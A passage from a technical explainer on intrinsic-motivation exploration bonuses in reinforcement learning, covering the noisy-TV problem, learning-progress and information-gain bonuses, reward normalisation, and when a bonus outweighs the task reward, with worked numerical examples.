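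The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning whether the agent used inverse-model features or fixed random features, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Inverse-model features failed here even though they had coped with white noise over 40% of the image. The white noise probably caused less trouble because it changed whatever the agent did, so it didn't help identify the action. The television picture changed when the agent switched channels, so it was good evidence of that action. Training therefore encouraged the encoder to record the picture, which the forward model could not predict. Inverse-model features don't filter out randomness that the agent can trigger.

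### Rewarding the fall in error

One fix is to reward the agent when the model's predictions improve, rather than when they are wrong. Once the model stops getting better at predicting the television, the agent gets no bonus for watching it, however large the error. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

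Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a method called learning progress monitoring that needs only one extra network. A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. Its error, ε, is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. A second network, the error model g, learns from a short record of recent errors to predict how large the error would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. The bonus is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

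bonus = g(o, a) − ε.

Because both terms are logarithms, the bonus depends on the ratio of the errors. If an update halves the mean squared error from 0.2 to 0.1, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. A later fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same bonus. For the coin flip, once the model has learned to predict 0.5, the error is 0.25 before and after each update, so the bonus is zero. With other kinds of noise, individual errors vary, but once learning stops, the positive and negative bonuses should roughly cancel.

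The error model provides an average error to compare with the new dynamics model's error on an observation. A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and use its single error on the same observation, but Hou and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because the difference between the two errors can be negative even when the model has learned something.

They also connect the bonus to information gain, which measures how much new data changes what is known about the model's parameters. Under their assumptions, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and one is zero exactly when the other is. They describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger bonus means a larger gain. The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, which a television in one room of a maze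 would violate.

### Information gain and disagreement between models

Another repair is to use information gain itself as the bonus. This requires a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible settings of its parameters θ. Each observation narrows the distribution, and the bonus is the resulting fall in entropy:

bonus = H(θ before the observation) − H(θ after it).

Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates this with a Bayesian neural network.

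*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that this bonus converges to zero as the agent collects more data, even if the environment remains noisy. The value of a policy under the mixed objective therefore converges to its value on the task alone, even with a fixed β, so in the limit the bonus does not bias the final policy. No such guarantee exists for prediction-error bonuses in a noisy environment.

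The proof assumes that each next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise. The model must also be able to represent that function, and the data must be sufficient to distinguish it from the alternatives. This rules out a weak model by assumption. And convergence can be very slow. For one class of models, Gaussian processes, the paper gives a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

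where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2 and two dimensions, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold drop takes 1,000 times as much data. With 20 dimensions it is −1/12, and the same drop takes a trillion times as much. A 1/√n bonus needs only 100 times as many visits, although its n counts visits to one state–action pair, while the n here counts all the data.

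There is also a practical problem. The training system can calculate information gain only after the agent has acted and the model has updated, so the agent can't use it to plan ahead. The paper therefore uses the expected information gain, which the training system can calculate before the agent acts. Gaussian processes and other Bayesian models can supply it, but a cheaper approximation uses an ensemble, a group of models trained on the agent's experience, each of which predicts a probability for every possible next state:

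expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

If both models in an ensemble of two predict a 50% chance of heads for the coin, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction. The expected gain is the difference between the two, which is zero because the models make the same prediction. If one model instead predicts a 100% chance of heads and the other a 100% chance of tails, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0. The expected gain is then 1 bit, since a single flip would show which model is wrong.

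With an ensemble, the bonus therefore measures disagreement between the models. A version that takes less compute ignores the probabilities and uses the variance of the models' predictions. For the coin, once every model predicts 0.5, the variance is zero, although each model's squared error is still 0.25. The predictions converge only after the models have had enough data, so a new source of noise can still attract the agent for a while.

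A bonus with a sound theory doesn't necessarily score well. In the same nine-room maze, without added noise, Pathak and colleagues report average scores of 100% for the curiosity module and 46% for VIME. The comparison is rough because the two bonuses were combined with different learning algorithms and the VIME result came from another research group.

### How the repairs perform under noise

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* tests the theory in Mountain Car, with random disturbances that are larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. While the car acted at random, the ensemble's prediction error levelled off well above zero, but the expected information gain kept falling towards zero. The paper then compares bonuses in an agent that used the learned model to plan 100 steps ahead. The agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs when the bonus was expected information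 gain, and in 8 of 20 when it was the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes noise with lack of knowledge. When the disturbances were equally large everywhere, it succeeded in 17 and 10 runs, respectively.

Much of this success depended on planning. In the version with equal disturbances, an agent that learned from the same bonuses without planning ahead averaged a return of −1,000 with either bonus, the same as random play. Even when a bonus ignores noise, the agent still has to learn value estimates that reflect it, and 1,000 steps were not enough.

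Hou and colleagues compared more methods, first in a test without an agent. The test had two transitions: an image of the digit 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps to do the same, and until then it gave the two transitions different bonuses. A third method, which rewards distance from earlier states, kept giving the random transition a larger bonus.

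The next experiment used a custom version of Mountain Car, with three small rewards at random places. In the noisy condition, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and gave the agent a random observation. The table shows how much of the state space the agent visited during training, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
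| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The agent with inverse-model features lost about 86% of its coverage, as the noisy-TV experiment would suggest, because the agent could trigger the noise in both experiments. RND lost 38%, so its fixed target protected it only partly. Part of each loss may have a cause other than attraction to noise. The car freezes whenever the extra control is above zero, so it has less time to explore even if the agent sets that control at random.

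Learning progress lost only 12%, but its lead of 6 percentage points over ensemble disagreement in the noisy condition is far from certain, because the standard deviation across its five runs was 14.6. Without noise, disagreement and inverse-model features both covered considerably more of the state space, so robustness to noise apparently comes with lower coverage when there is no noise.

The results from a 3D maze with 2,176 states and no task reward are also unclear. With learning progress as the bonus, the agent reached an average of 1,348 states across three conditions, 95 more than with the next best method. It reached 1,434 when one wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. These figures imply that it reached about 1,269 in the maze without noise, where the best method reached 1,276. Noise is unlikely to have helped the agent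 explore, so the 165-state difference between the noisy wall and no noise suggests that a lead of 95 could be due to chance.

Hou and colleagues also added random photographs to three Atari games, this time keeping the task reward. The agent saw a photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. With learning progress, the score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. A method that rewards distance between states had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but lost all of it when the photographs were added. None of these games is on Bellemare and colleagues' list of hard-exploration games with sparse rewards, so the test shows that noise did little harm to the learning-progress agent in games where it could already score easily. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is on the list, learning progress led to a meaningful score within 20 million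 steps, while RND needed at least 40 million, but that comparison had no added noise.

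## How are the bonus and the task reward combined during training?

Several settings besides the bonus weight β determine how much the bonus counts. The training system may rescale either reward, discount the two at different rates, or let bonus returns continue after an episode ends. The RND agent of Burda and colleagues, for example, does all three.

### One round of training

The RND agent learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agent plays 128 copies of the game in parallel, and Burda and colleagues train it in rounds:

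1. The policy picks an action in each copy. The game returns a new screen and a task reward, which the training system clips to between −1 and 1.
2. The training system calculates the bonus, which is the predictor network's error on the new screen.
3. After 128 steps, it divides the bonuses by a running estimate of their spread.
4. For each action, it calculates one advantage from the task rewards and another from the bonuses. An advantage is the amount by which the return exceeded the value function's prediction.
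5. It adds the advantages, with a weight of 2 on the task and 1 on the bonus, and makes actions with a positive total more likely.
6. It trains the predictor on some of the same screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens in later rounds.

The weights of 2 and 1 are equivalent to a β of 0.5. This value alone doesn't determine the balance between the bonus and the task reward, because nearly every other step in the list also changes it.

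### Getting the rewards onto one scale

Raw bonuses have no natural unit. An RND bonus is a squared error, so if every error doubles, the bonus quadruples. Burda and colleagues note that the bonus's scale varies greatly between environments and during training, which makes it hard to find settings that work in all cases.

Suppose two games each give a task reward of 1 about every 100 steps, and β is 0.5 in both. The numbers are invented.

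| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw bonus per step | 0.0002 | 2 |
| β × raw bonus over 100 steps | 0.01 | 100 |
| Task reward over 100 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of bonus returns | 0.01 | 100 |
| β × normalised bonus over 100 steps | 1 | 1 |

With raw bonuses, the agent in game A can almost ignore novelty, while the agent in game B earns a hundred times as much from novelty as from the task. Dividing the bonus by the standard deviation of the bonus returns gives both games the same balance between novelty and task reward.

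That standard deviation can't be calculated directly, because a return depends on future bonuses and RND's bonus returns never end. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes discounting past bonuses instead. At each step, the training system multiplies a running total by γ and adds the new bonus. It then uses the standard deviation of these totals.

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much normalisation matters for eight bonuses in *Super Mario Bros.* without task reward and in a MiniGrid task with a locked door. Without normalisation, almost all the agents failed to explore. In *Super Mario Bros.*, rescaling the bonuses by their minimum and maximum was more reliable than dividing them by a running standard deviation.

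Normalisation can also undo the fading of the bonus. If every bonus falls to a tenth of its former size and the running estimate falls by the same factor, the normalised bonuses are as large as before. An estimate that averages over all of training falls more slowly, so the normalised bonuses still shrink somewhat.

*DEIR* (2023) also subtracts the running mean before dividing. The average bonus is then close to zero, and states less novel than usual carry a penalty, so the agent can't collect bonuses merely by staying alive.

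*Beyond Surprise* (2023) divides the bonus by its standard deviation during training, and subtracts the mean only when comparing bonuses from different methods. It does so because one method might give every step a bonus of 200, while another gives 1 to novel steps and 0 to the rest. The first bonus is far larger but doesn't distinguish novel steps from familiar ones.

The scale of the inputs matters too. RND's target network is fixed, so it can't adjust to unusually bright or dark screens, and its output may barely change from one screen to the next. The predictor then has almost nothing to learn, and new screens earn little more than old ones. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running mean, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. When Yuan and colleagues simply divided pixel values by 255, RND scored zero in *Super Mario Bros.*

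### Rescaling the task reward

The balance depends just as much on the size of the task reward. Clipping this reward to between −1 and 1 makes it easier to use one β for many games, but it changes the task. Rewards of 100 and 1,000 points both become 1, so the agent isn't trained to prefer the larger one, even though the designer will judge the agent on its unclipped score. Burda and colleagues do not clip the bonus, so the bonus for one very unfamiliar screen can still outweigh any single task reward.

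*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* divides the task reward by the standard deviation of its discounted running total. This preserves the difference between large and small rewards.

*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) ties the size of the task reward to the bonus. It first divides the bonus by its standard deviation and keeps a running mean of the result, m. Reaching the goal then earns

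3 × m / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for the bonus. The fraction is what the agent would get by collecting the average bonus forever, so the goal is always worth three times that. With m = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 150. The paper also tried fixed weights between 0.001 and 1 on the bonus, with and without normalisation, and found that this rule worked best for every algorithm it tested.

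None of these rules accounts for how hard the task reward is to find. *PC-MLP*'s weight of 1 was too weak in Mountain Car and too strong in tasks with frequent rewards, and a common scale may not fix this kind of problem.

Some systems also normalise the advantages, dividing them by their standard deviation just before the policy update. Until the agent finds a task reward, nearly all of the total advantage comes from the bonus. Dividing that total by its standard deviation then cancels the bonus weight β, so the agent seeks novelty about equally strongly whether β is 0.01 or 1. *DEIR* reports that normalising advantages sped up learning in MiniGrid. In ProcGen, another set of games, it helped early exploration, but the policy sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, so the paper used it only in MiniGrid.

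### Two value heads

A return is a sum of rewards, so the training system can estimate the task part and the bonus part separately. In RND, the value network has two outputs, called value heads, one for each part, and their predictions add up to the total value. The heads can use different discount factors. Burda and colleagues chose 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus.

A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value with a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.7% with 0.99. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would barely take the next one into account.

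Burda and colleagues tested different discount factors for the task reward and the bonus. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but also raising the bonus discount factor to 0.999 lowered the score. This surprised them because the higher bonus discount factor had done no harm when the agent trained on the bonus alone. One possible reason is that a steady stream of bonuses is worth ten times as much at 0.999 as at 0.99, which increases the bonus's influence, although normalisation partly offsets this.

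These comparisons are noisy. When Burda and colleagues reran their best setting with new random seeds, the results differed greatly from those of the first runs. They suspect that the outcome depends mostly on early all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right.

The benefit of two heads is less clear when the discount factors are the same. Burda and colleagues found that a single head did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the episode, although they had expected two heads to help because each gets its own training signal. In a ProcGen maze game, however, Yuan and colleagues found that two heads outperformed a simple sum. The benefit was clearest in a single fixed maze, which the agent without a bonus never solved. With 200 different mazes, that agent reached the goal half the time, and bonuses did not significantly improve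 on this.

A second head may also help regardless of how the two rewards are balanced, because predicting bonuses gives the network extra training. For this reason, *When should agents explore?* (2021) warns against comparing its two-headed agent directly with versions that have one head. That agent learns Q values and uses a discount factor of 0.997 for both rewards. One drawback of sharing a network, according to *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, is that rewards on different scales effectively give the two predictions different learning rates.

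### Letting bonus returns run past the end of an episode

A return normally includes only the rewards up to the end of the episode. If the bonus return also stops there, an agent that dies loses the bonus for everything it could have discovered later. Burda and colleagues contrast this with a human player who attempts a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room. The player will probably die, but she can start again, so she loses only the time it takes to replay the beginning.

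Suppose an agent can either stay in familiar surroundings and collect bonuses with a total discounted value of 10, or try a jump that succeeds one time in five and leads to a room worth 30. A failed jump kills the agent. If the bonus return stops at death, the jump is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the agent stays where it is. If the return continues into the next game, where the bonuses available from the start are worth 8, the jump is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4, so the agent tries it.

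Letting task returns continue past the end of a game would be harmful. If a reward were 20 steps from the start, the agent could collect it, die on purpose and repeat. It would collect 50 rewards in 1,000 steps, but only one per game. Burda and colleagues therefore stop task returns at the end of each game and let only bonus returns continue, which requires two value heads.

Stopping the bonus return at death can help with the task, because it penalizes dying and in many games a player who survives longer scores more. Burda and colleagues regard this as a leak of information about the task, which is a problem for an experimenter who wants to measure exploration alone, though a designer who only wants a high score might welcome it.

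In *Montezuma's Revenge* without task reward, agents explored more rooms and scored more when their bonus returns continued past death than when the returns stopped there. With continuing returns and a bonus discount of 0.999, one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, agents with continuing returns still explored more rooms, but their average score was about the same as that of agents whose returns stopped at death. They think this is because the task reward already preserved useful behaviour.

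Other comparisons often leave these techniques out. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added RND's bonus to a different learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it on the task reward plus β times the bonus. They left out RND's other techniques, which they call critical to its final performance, so their results are evidence about the bonus rather than the complete RND agent.

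### When the bonus shrinks but the estimates don't

Because bonuses keep shrinking, the value function's estimates lag behind the returns they are meant to predict. Suppose each update moves an estimate 10% of the way towards the latest return. If the estimate is 1 and the bonus it was based on drops to zero, the estimate takes 22 updates to fall below 0.1. Estimates for earlier states take longer.

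The problem is worse for algorithms that use a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they repeatedly draw training examples from. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that these algorithms usually calculate the bonus when the agent visits a state and store it with the rest of the experience. The buffer then contains bonuses from many stages of training, and the agent learns from all of them as if they were current.

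For a bonus of 1/√n, the bonuses stored over 100 visits to a state average 0.186, while the current bonus is 0.1. The gap can be much wider with pseudo-counts, because a state that the agent visited once, early on, stays in the buffer with its full bonus even if thousands of visits to similar states have since made it familiar.

Whitney and colleagues solve this by storing only the raw experience and recalculating the bonus whenever they train on an example. This takes extra computation, because every example has to go through the bonus model each time.

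They also describe a problem that arises even without a buffer. If the policy changes only between episodes, the agent can go to the most novel state it knows and stay there until the episode ends, even though the bonus there shrinks with every step. It may therefore explore only one new state per episode. To avoid this, they update the part of the agent that pursues the bonus more often and with a higher learning rate. In a 40 × 40 grid without task reward, an agent with an ordinary bonus covered the grid much faster than one acting randomly, and these changes sped it up further.

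PPO avoids most of the replay problem because it discards each batch of experience after a few passes. The agent still has to reach a bonus before it fades. Burda and colleagues expected running more parallel copies of the game to help, since the policy would learn from more experience in each update. To keep the bonus from fading faster, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the data as they added copies, about 3% with 1,024. An agent with memory averaged 7,570 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* with 32 copies and 10,070 with 1,024. Training with 1,024 copies used ten times as many frames, but larger batches also led to higher scores after a similar number of updates.

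### Weighing the two values when the agent acts

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* proposes not to add the rewards at all. The agent learns one value function, Q, from the task reward and another, U, from the bonus. It combines them only when it chooses an action, by picking the one with the highest

Q(s,a) + κU(s,a).

Here κ plays the same role as β. Suppose going left has Q = 0.5 and U = 0.1, and going right has Q = 0.3 and U = 0.6. With κ = 1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so the agent goes right. If κ drops below 0.4, the agent goes left instead, without any retraining. If the values were exact and the weight never changed, adding the rewards first would lead to the same choice. Learning Q and U separately makes it possible to change the weight at any time and to see what the agent has learned about the task alone. RND's two heads do not allow this, because its policy is a separate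 network that has already learned from the combined advantages.

The bonus still affects Q, because Q estimates the task reward that the agent will earn with its current behaviour, which includes exploring. But the reward Q learns from no longer changes over time.

The paper compares the two approaches on small grid worlds, using the same learning algorithm and the same count-based bonus. In Cliff Walking, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. After 30 episodes, the experimenters set the exploration weight to zero and stopped all learning. The agent with separate values kept its high returns, while the agent with summed rewards saw its returns drop sharply. This is a harsh test for summed rewards, because that agent could not unlearn the old bonuses.

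In the Taxi task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up a passenger and dropping them off at the right place. Each pickup or drop-off in the wrong place gives a reward of -0.1. Exploration stopped once the agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row.

| Method | Runs that reached the target | Episodes needed | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no bonus | 0% | – | – |
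| Summed rewards | 90% | 242 | −33.26 |
| Separate values | 90% | 111 | 0.08 |

The agent with summed rewards averaged −33.26, which means it made more than 300 wrong pickups or drop-offs per episode, even though it had just passed the test. The agent with separate values did far better, but its average was also slightly below the target.

The same paper extends the idea to tasks with continuous movement, using a method called EMU-Q. Its bonus measures how uncertain the agent is about Q, and the training system recalculates all past bonuses after every episode to keep them current. On seven control tasks that reward only success, EMU-Q reached the goal within 100 episodes in 93% of runs on average, compared with 75% for VIME, the information-gain method, which adds its bonus to the task reward. When VIME succeeded, it was often faster. In a lunar landing task, it needed about 4 episodes to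 EMU-Q's 29. The methods also differ in their bonuses and learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the values separate.

Whitney and colleagues tested that effect more directly on robot control tasks. They took an agent that learned from summed rewards and gave it two Q functions instead, then trained its policy to maximise their sum. The modified agent did worse on every task. It used a fixed weight, so it couldn't benefit from changing the balance during training, which is the main advantage that *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* claims for separate values.

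## When does the bonus outweigh the task?

An agent with perfectly accurate value estimates can still neglect the task, because the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus may earn very little task reward. Compare a worker policy, which does the task well, with a tourist policy, which collects more novelty. The tourist policy comes out ahead on the mixed objective exactly when

β > (task return it gives up) / (bonus return it gains).

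If touring loses 3 points of task return and adds 20 points of bonus return, it gives a higher total return for every β above 0.15. β is therefore the amount of task reward the agent will give up for one more unit of bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the same idea as a constrained problem, in which the agent earns as much task reward as it can while collecting at least a set amount of bonus. That required amount does not fall once the agent has learned all it needs for the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* illustrates the result with an agent that follows a corridor full of novelty away from task rewards it could easily have found.

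### Comparing rates

An invented example shows where the threshold lies. An agent can switch without penalty between two areas it has already found, a workshop and a gallery. The workshop is so familiar that the agent earns no bonus there, only a task reward of 0.1 per step. The gallery gives a bonus but no task reward.

Suppose first that the bonus stays at 1, as it might in front of a noisy TV. The agent then earns β per step in the gallery. With discount factor γ, staying in the gallery forever is worth β/(1 − γ) and staying in the workshop is worth 0.1/(1 − γ). The discount factor cancels, so the agent stays in the gallery forever if β is above 0.1, and more training doesn't help.

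The threshold for β rises with distance. If the gallery is 100 steps away and γ is 0.99, the agent values the gallery's rewards at 37% of what they would be worth next door, so an agent in the workshop will leave only if β exceeds 0.27.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) report an experiment in which a large enough bonus weight pulled the agent away from the task. The environment had eight states in a row, with a task reward only at the far end and a noisy TV near the start. The agent could flip the TV at random between two states. The bonus was the weight times half the prediction error. Half the time, the model's prediction about the TV was off by 1, so watching earned an average bonus of a quarter of the weight per step. With a weight of 4 or more, that average was at least 1 per step, and the agent reliably learned to watch the TV and earned almost no task reward.

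A bonus can also stay high without any randomness in the environment. In another of their experiments, the agent could pull any of 100 levers, one of which always gave a task reward of 10. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, so it rewarded variety, and it never ran out because it depended only on recent behaviour. An agent that always pulls the right lever gets 10 per step from the task and no bonus. One that rotates through the right lever and nine others averages only 1 per step from the task, but about 23 from the bonus if entropy is measured in natural units. The trained agent alternated between the right lever and others.

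### When a count-based bonus fades too late

If the gallery has a count-based bonus of 1/√n multiplied by β, the result drops below the workshop's 0.1 after (β/0.1)² visits to a state, which is 100 visits for β = 1 and 10,000 for β = 10.

These are visits per state, so the time the agent spends in the gallery also depends on how many states the gallery contains. The table assumes that the agent spreads its visits evenly.

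| States in the gallery | Steps before the workshop wins, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

With a million states and a training budget of 200 million steps, an agent with β = 1 spends half the budget in the gallery. With β = 10, the bonus would take 50 times the budget to fade enough, so the agent does not return to the task before training ends.

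For each state in the gallery, the agent gives up 0.1 points of task reward on each of 100β² visits. That is 10β² points per state, so doubling β quadruples the loss. If the bonus shrank as 1/n instead, the agent would switch to the workshop after only 10β visits per state.

The example leaves out a lot:

- The agent knows exactly what each area is worth. Real value estimates lag behind a shrinking bonus, which keeps the agent in the gallery longer.
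- Each state has its own count. If similar states share counts, the bonus fades sooner.
- The bonus keeps its original scale. Normalisation can partly undo the fading.
- The gallery leads nowhere. If a better workshop lay behind it, the visit might pay for itself.
- The agent has already found the task reward, so the task competes with the bonus from the start.

### Totals grow while averages shrink

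A count-based bonus fades to zero, but the total that the agent can collect from it has no upper limit. After n visits to one state, the sum

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n

lies between 2√(n + 1) − 2 and 2√n.

| Visits | Total bonus | Average per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 0.002 |

An agent that maximised its average reward over an endless run would not give up any task reward for this bonus, at least with a finite number of states, because the bonus would add nothing to that average. But training runs have a limited number of steps, so the total bonus still matters.

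Suppose β is 1 and the agent must choose one area for the whole run. In a gallery with a single state, the total bonus exceeds the workshop's total for about 370 steps, even though the bonus for the next visit drops below 0.1 after 100 steps. Similarly, a replay buffer full of old bonuses can keep an agent in the gallery too long.

The total bonus also depends on how many different states the agent visits. In 10,000 steps, an agent collects 198.5 from a single state, but about 1,859 if it divides its time equally among 100 states. This is why the bonus makes an agent explore, but it rewards the agent just as much for visiting states that differ only in trivial ways.

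### Novelty is worth what the agent can do with it

Time in the gallery isn't wasted if the agent learns something there that later earns more task reward. To measure this, Lidayan and colleagues include the agent's knowledge in the state. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), where a state combines the agent's physical situation s with its history h, which is everything it has observed so far. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates these probabilities from its observations.

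Let V\*(s, h) be the task return that an ideal learner would expect from this point on, including any reward it gives up while exploring. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts:

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the very start, before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of information, meaning how much more the agent can expect from this situation because of what it has learned. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an ideal learner with only its prior.

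In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives a reward of 21 per step when eaten. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5. The bush has a 10% chance of being food that gives a reward of 150 per step, and is otherwise worthless. The discount factor is 0.95.

If the caterpillar stays on the weed, its return is 21/0.05 = 420. If it goes to the bush and takes a bite, there are two possible outcomes:

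- With probability 0.1 it finds food and stays, for a return of 150/0.05 = 3,000 from the first bite.
- With probability 0.9 it finds nothing and goes back to the weed, for a return of −5 × 0.95 + 420 × 0.95² ≈ 374.

The average is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637. After discounting by one step and subtracting 5 for the journey, exploring is worth 0.95 × 637 − 5 ≈ 600, so an ideal learner checks the bush.

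Many common algorithms would not go to the bush. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing the best policy under their current beliefs, without allowing for what they will learn. Such an agent evaluates going to the bush as if it would stay there whatever it found, and that plan is worth only 280. It therefore prefers the weed at 420 and never discovers whether the bush has food. A one-off bonus worth more than 140 for reaching the bush would correct this mistake.

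If the chance of food is instead 1%, exploring is worth about 376, and the caterpillar should stay where it is. The break-even chance is about 2.8%. A count-based bonus would be the same size as before, because the bush is just as new to the caterpillar, so the designer can't judge from novelty alone whether the trip is worthwhile.

The value of information can be negative. When the caterpillar is on the weed and doesn't know what is in the bush, it can expect 600. This falls to 420 if it knows the bush is empty and rises to 2,845 if it knows there is food. Averaged over both cases, knowing in advance what is in the bush is worth about 62.

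Lidayan and colleagues also prove that an agent's expected shortfall against the ideal learner is the discounted sum of what it loses at each step by choosing a worse action. A bonus helps if it changes those choices for the better. Whether it does depends on the environment:

- Prediction error is a good guide if little is random and most of what the agent can learn is relevant to the task.
- Visit counts are a good guide if new states tend to be worth exploring. They fail in front of an "infinite TV", which has an endless supply of different and useless channels.
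- Information gain is a good guide if everything about the environment is useful. It becomes a distraction if there are many irrelevant things to learn.

Despite the convergence proof for information gain, the agent may use up most of its training before the bonus fades, learning facts that never affect its reward.

An ideal learner doesn't explore as thoroughly as possible, either. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng prove that a simple algorithm very probably comes close to the ideal Bayesian learner after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They call algorithms with MBIE-EB's kind of guarantee extremely cautious, and theirs explores much more greedily. But even the ideal learner may never find the best policy. If the discount factor is below about 0.82, the caterpillar should never check the bush, because the likely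 short-term loss outweighs the possible gain. A designer who cares only about the finished agent, not reward lost in training, may want more exploration than the ideal learner does.

### A bonus that makes the agent miss the informative choice

Viteri and colleagues show that maximising an exploration bonus doesn't necessarily give the agent the most informative experience available. They leave out the task reward and study a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

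When the machine starts, the agent has to choose one of two permanent modes:

- In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display is then off for good.
- In play mode, the agent never gets this answer, but the display stays on. It shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour chosen by a fair coin flip.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It already knows how the display works, so the display has nothing to teach it.

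Viteri and colleagues show that inspection mode is strictly more informative than play mode, because the record from inspection can be used to simulate the record from play, but not the reverse. To simulate play, an agent that inspected copies its own record of the alarm and generates the display's output from the known rule, with its own coin flips. An agent that played can't tell whether a silent alarm will ring later or never ring, however long it has waited, and the two cases require different answers. Any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

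### Why the maximisers choose to play

Viteri and colleagues prove that several standard rewards are highest for agents that skip inspection.

A count-based bonus favours playing over inspecting because playing gives more varied observations. The machine produces only four observations, labelled 0 to 3. After inspection, the display always gives a 0 and the alarm gives a 0 except when it rings, so the agent sees at most two observations other than 0 in the whole run. Its total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the right button sees a steady mixture of labels and collects at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 10,000 steps, the total is at most 202 with inspection and at least 278 with play. These bounds imply that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest possible total bonus skips inspection.

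The result depends on adding up bonuses over a finite run. In an endless run, every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero, so inspection and play tie on both measures.

Rewarding surprise, measured by negative log-probability, leads to the same choice. The first observation carries two bits of surprise on average in either mode. After that, in play mode, the coin flip adds another bit each time the display changes, while a blank display adds none. The agent therefore skips inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

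Empowerment rewards the agent for being able to influence what it will observe. It is one bit when the observation comes from an active display, because the agent can determine the digit, and zero when the display is off. An agent that maximises empowerment keeps the display on.

These proofs concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, in an environment where the startup choice is final. They don't show that an agent would fail to get the answer during training, which usually involves many restarts. An agent that tried both modes would have the answer in its data even if it later settled on play. If the agent could inspect and then turn the display back on, it would have no reason to skip inspection.

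The proofs also don't show that the agent loses task reward by skipping inspection, because the setup has no task reward. By Lidayan and colleagues' standard, learning whether the alarm will ever ring is worthless if no future reward depends on it. If the designer instead gave the agent R points for correctly saying, right after startup, whether the alarm would ever ring, an agent that inspected would earn R. An agent that played would have to guess and would earn R/2 on average, because Viteri and colleagues give each possibility a probability of one half. Over 10,000 steps with β = 1, the count-based bonus is at least 76 points higher for playing than for inspecting. Inspecting would earn only R/2 more task reward, so the bonus would outweigh the task for any R up to about 150.

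### Rewards that lead to inspection

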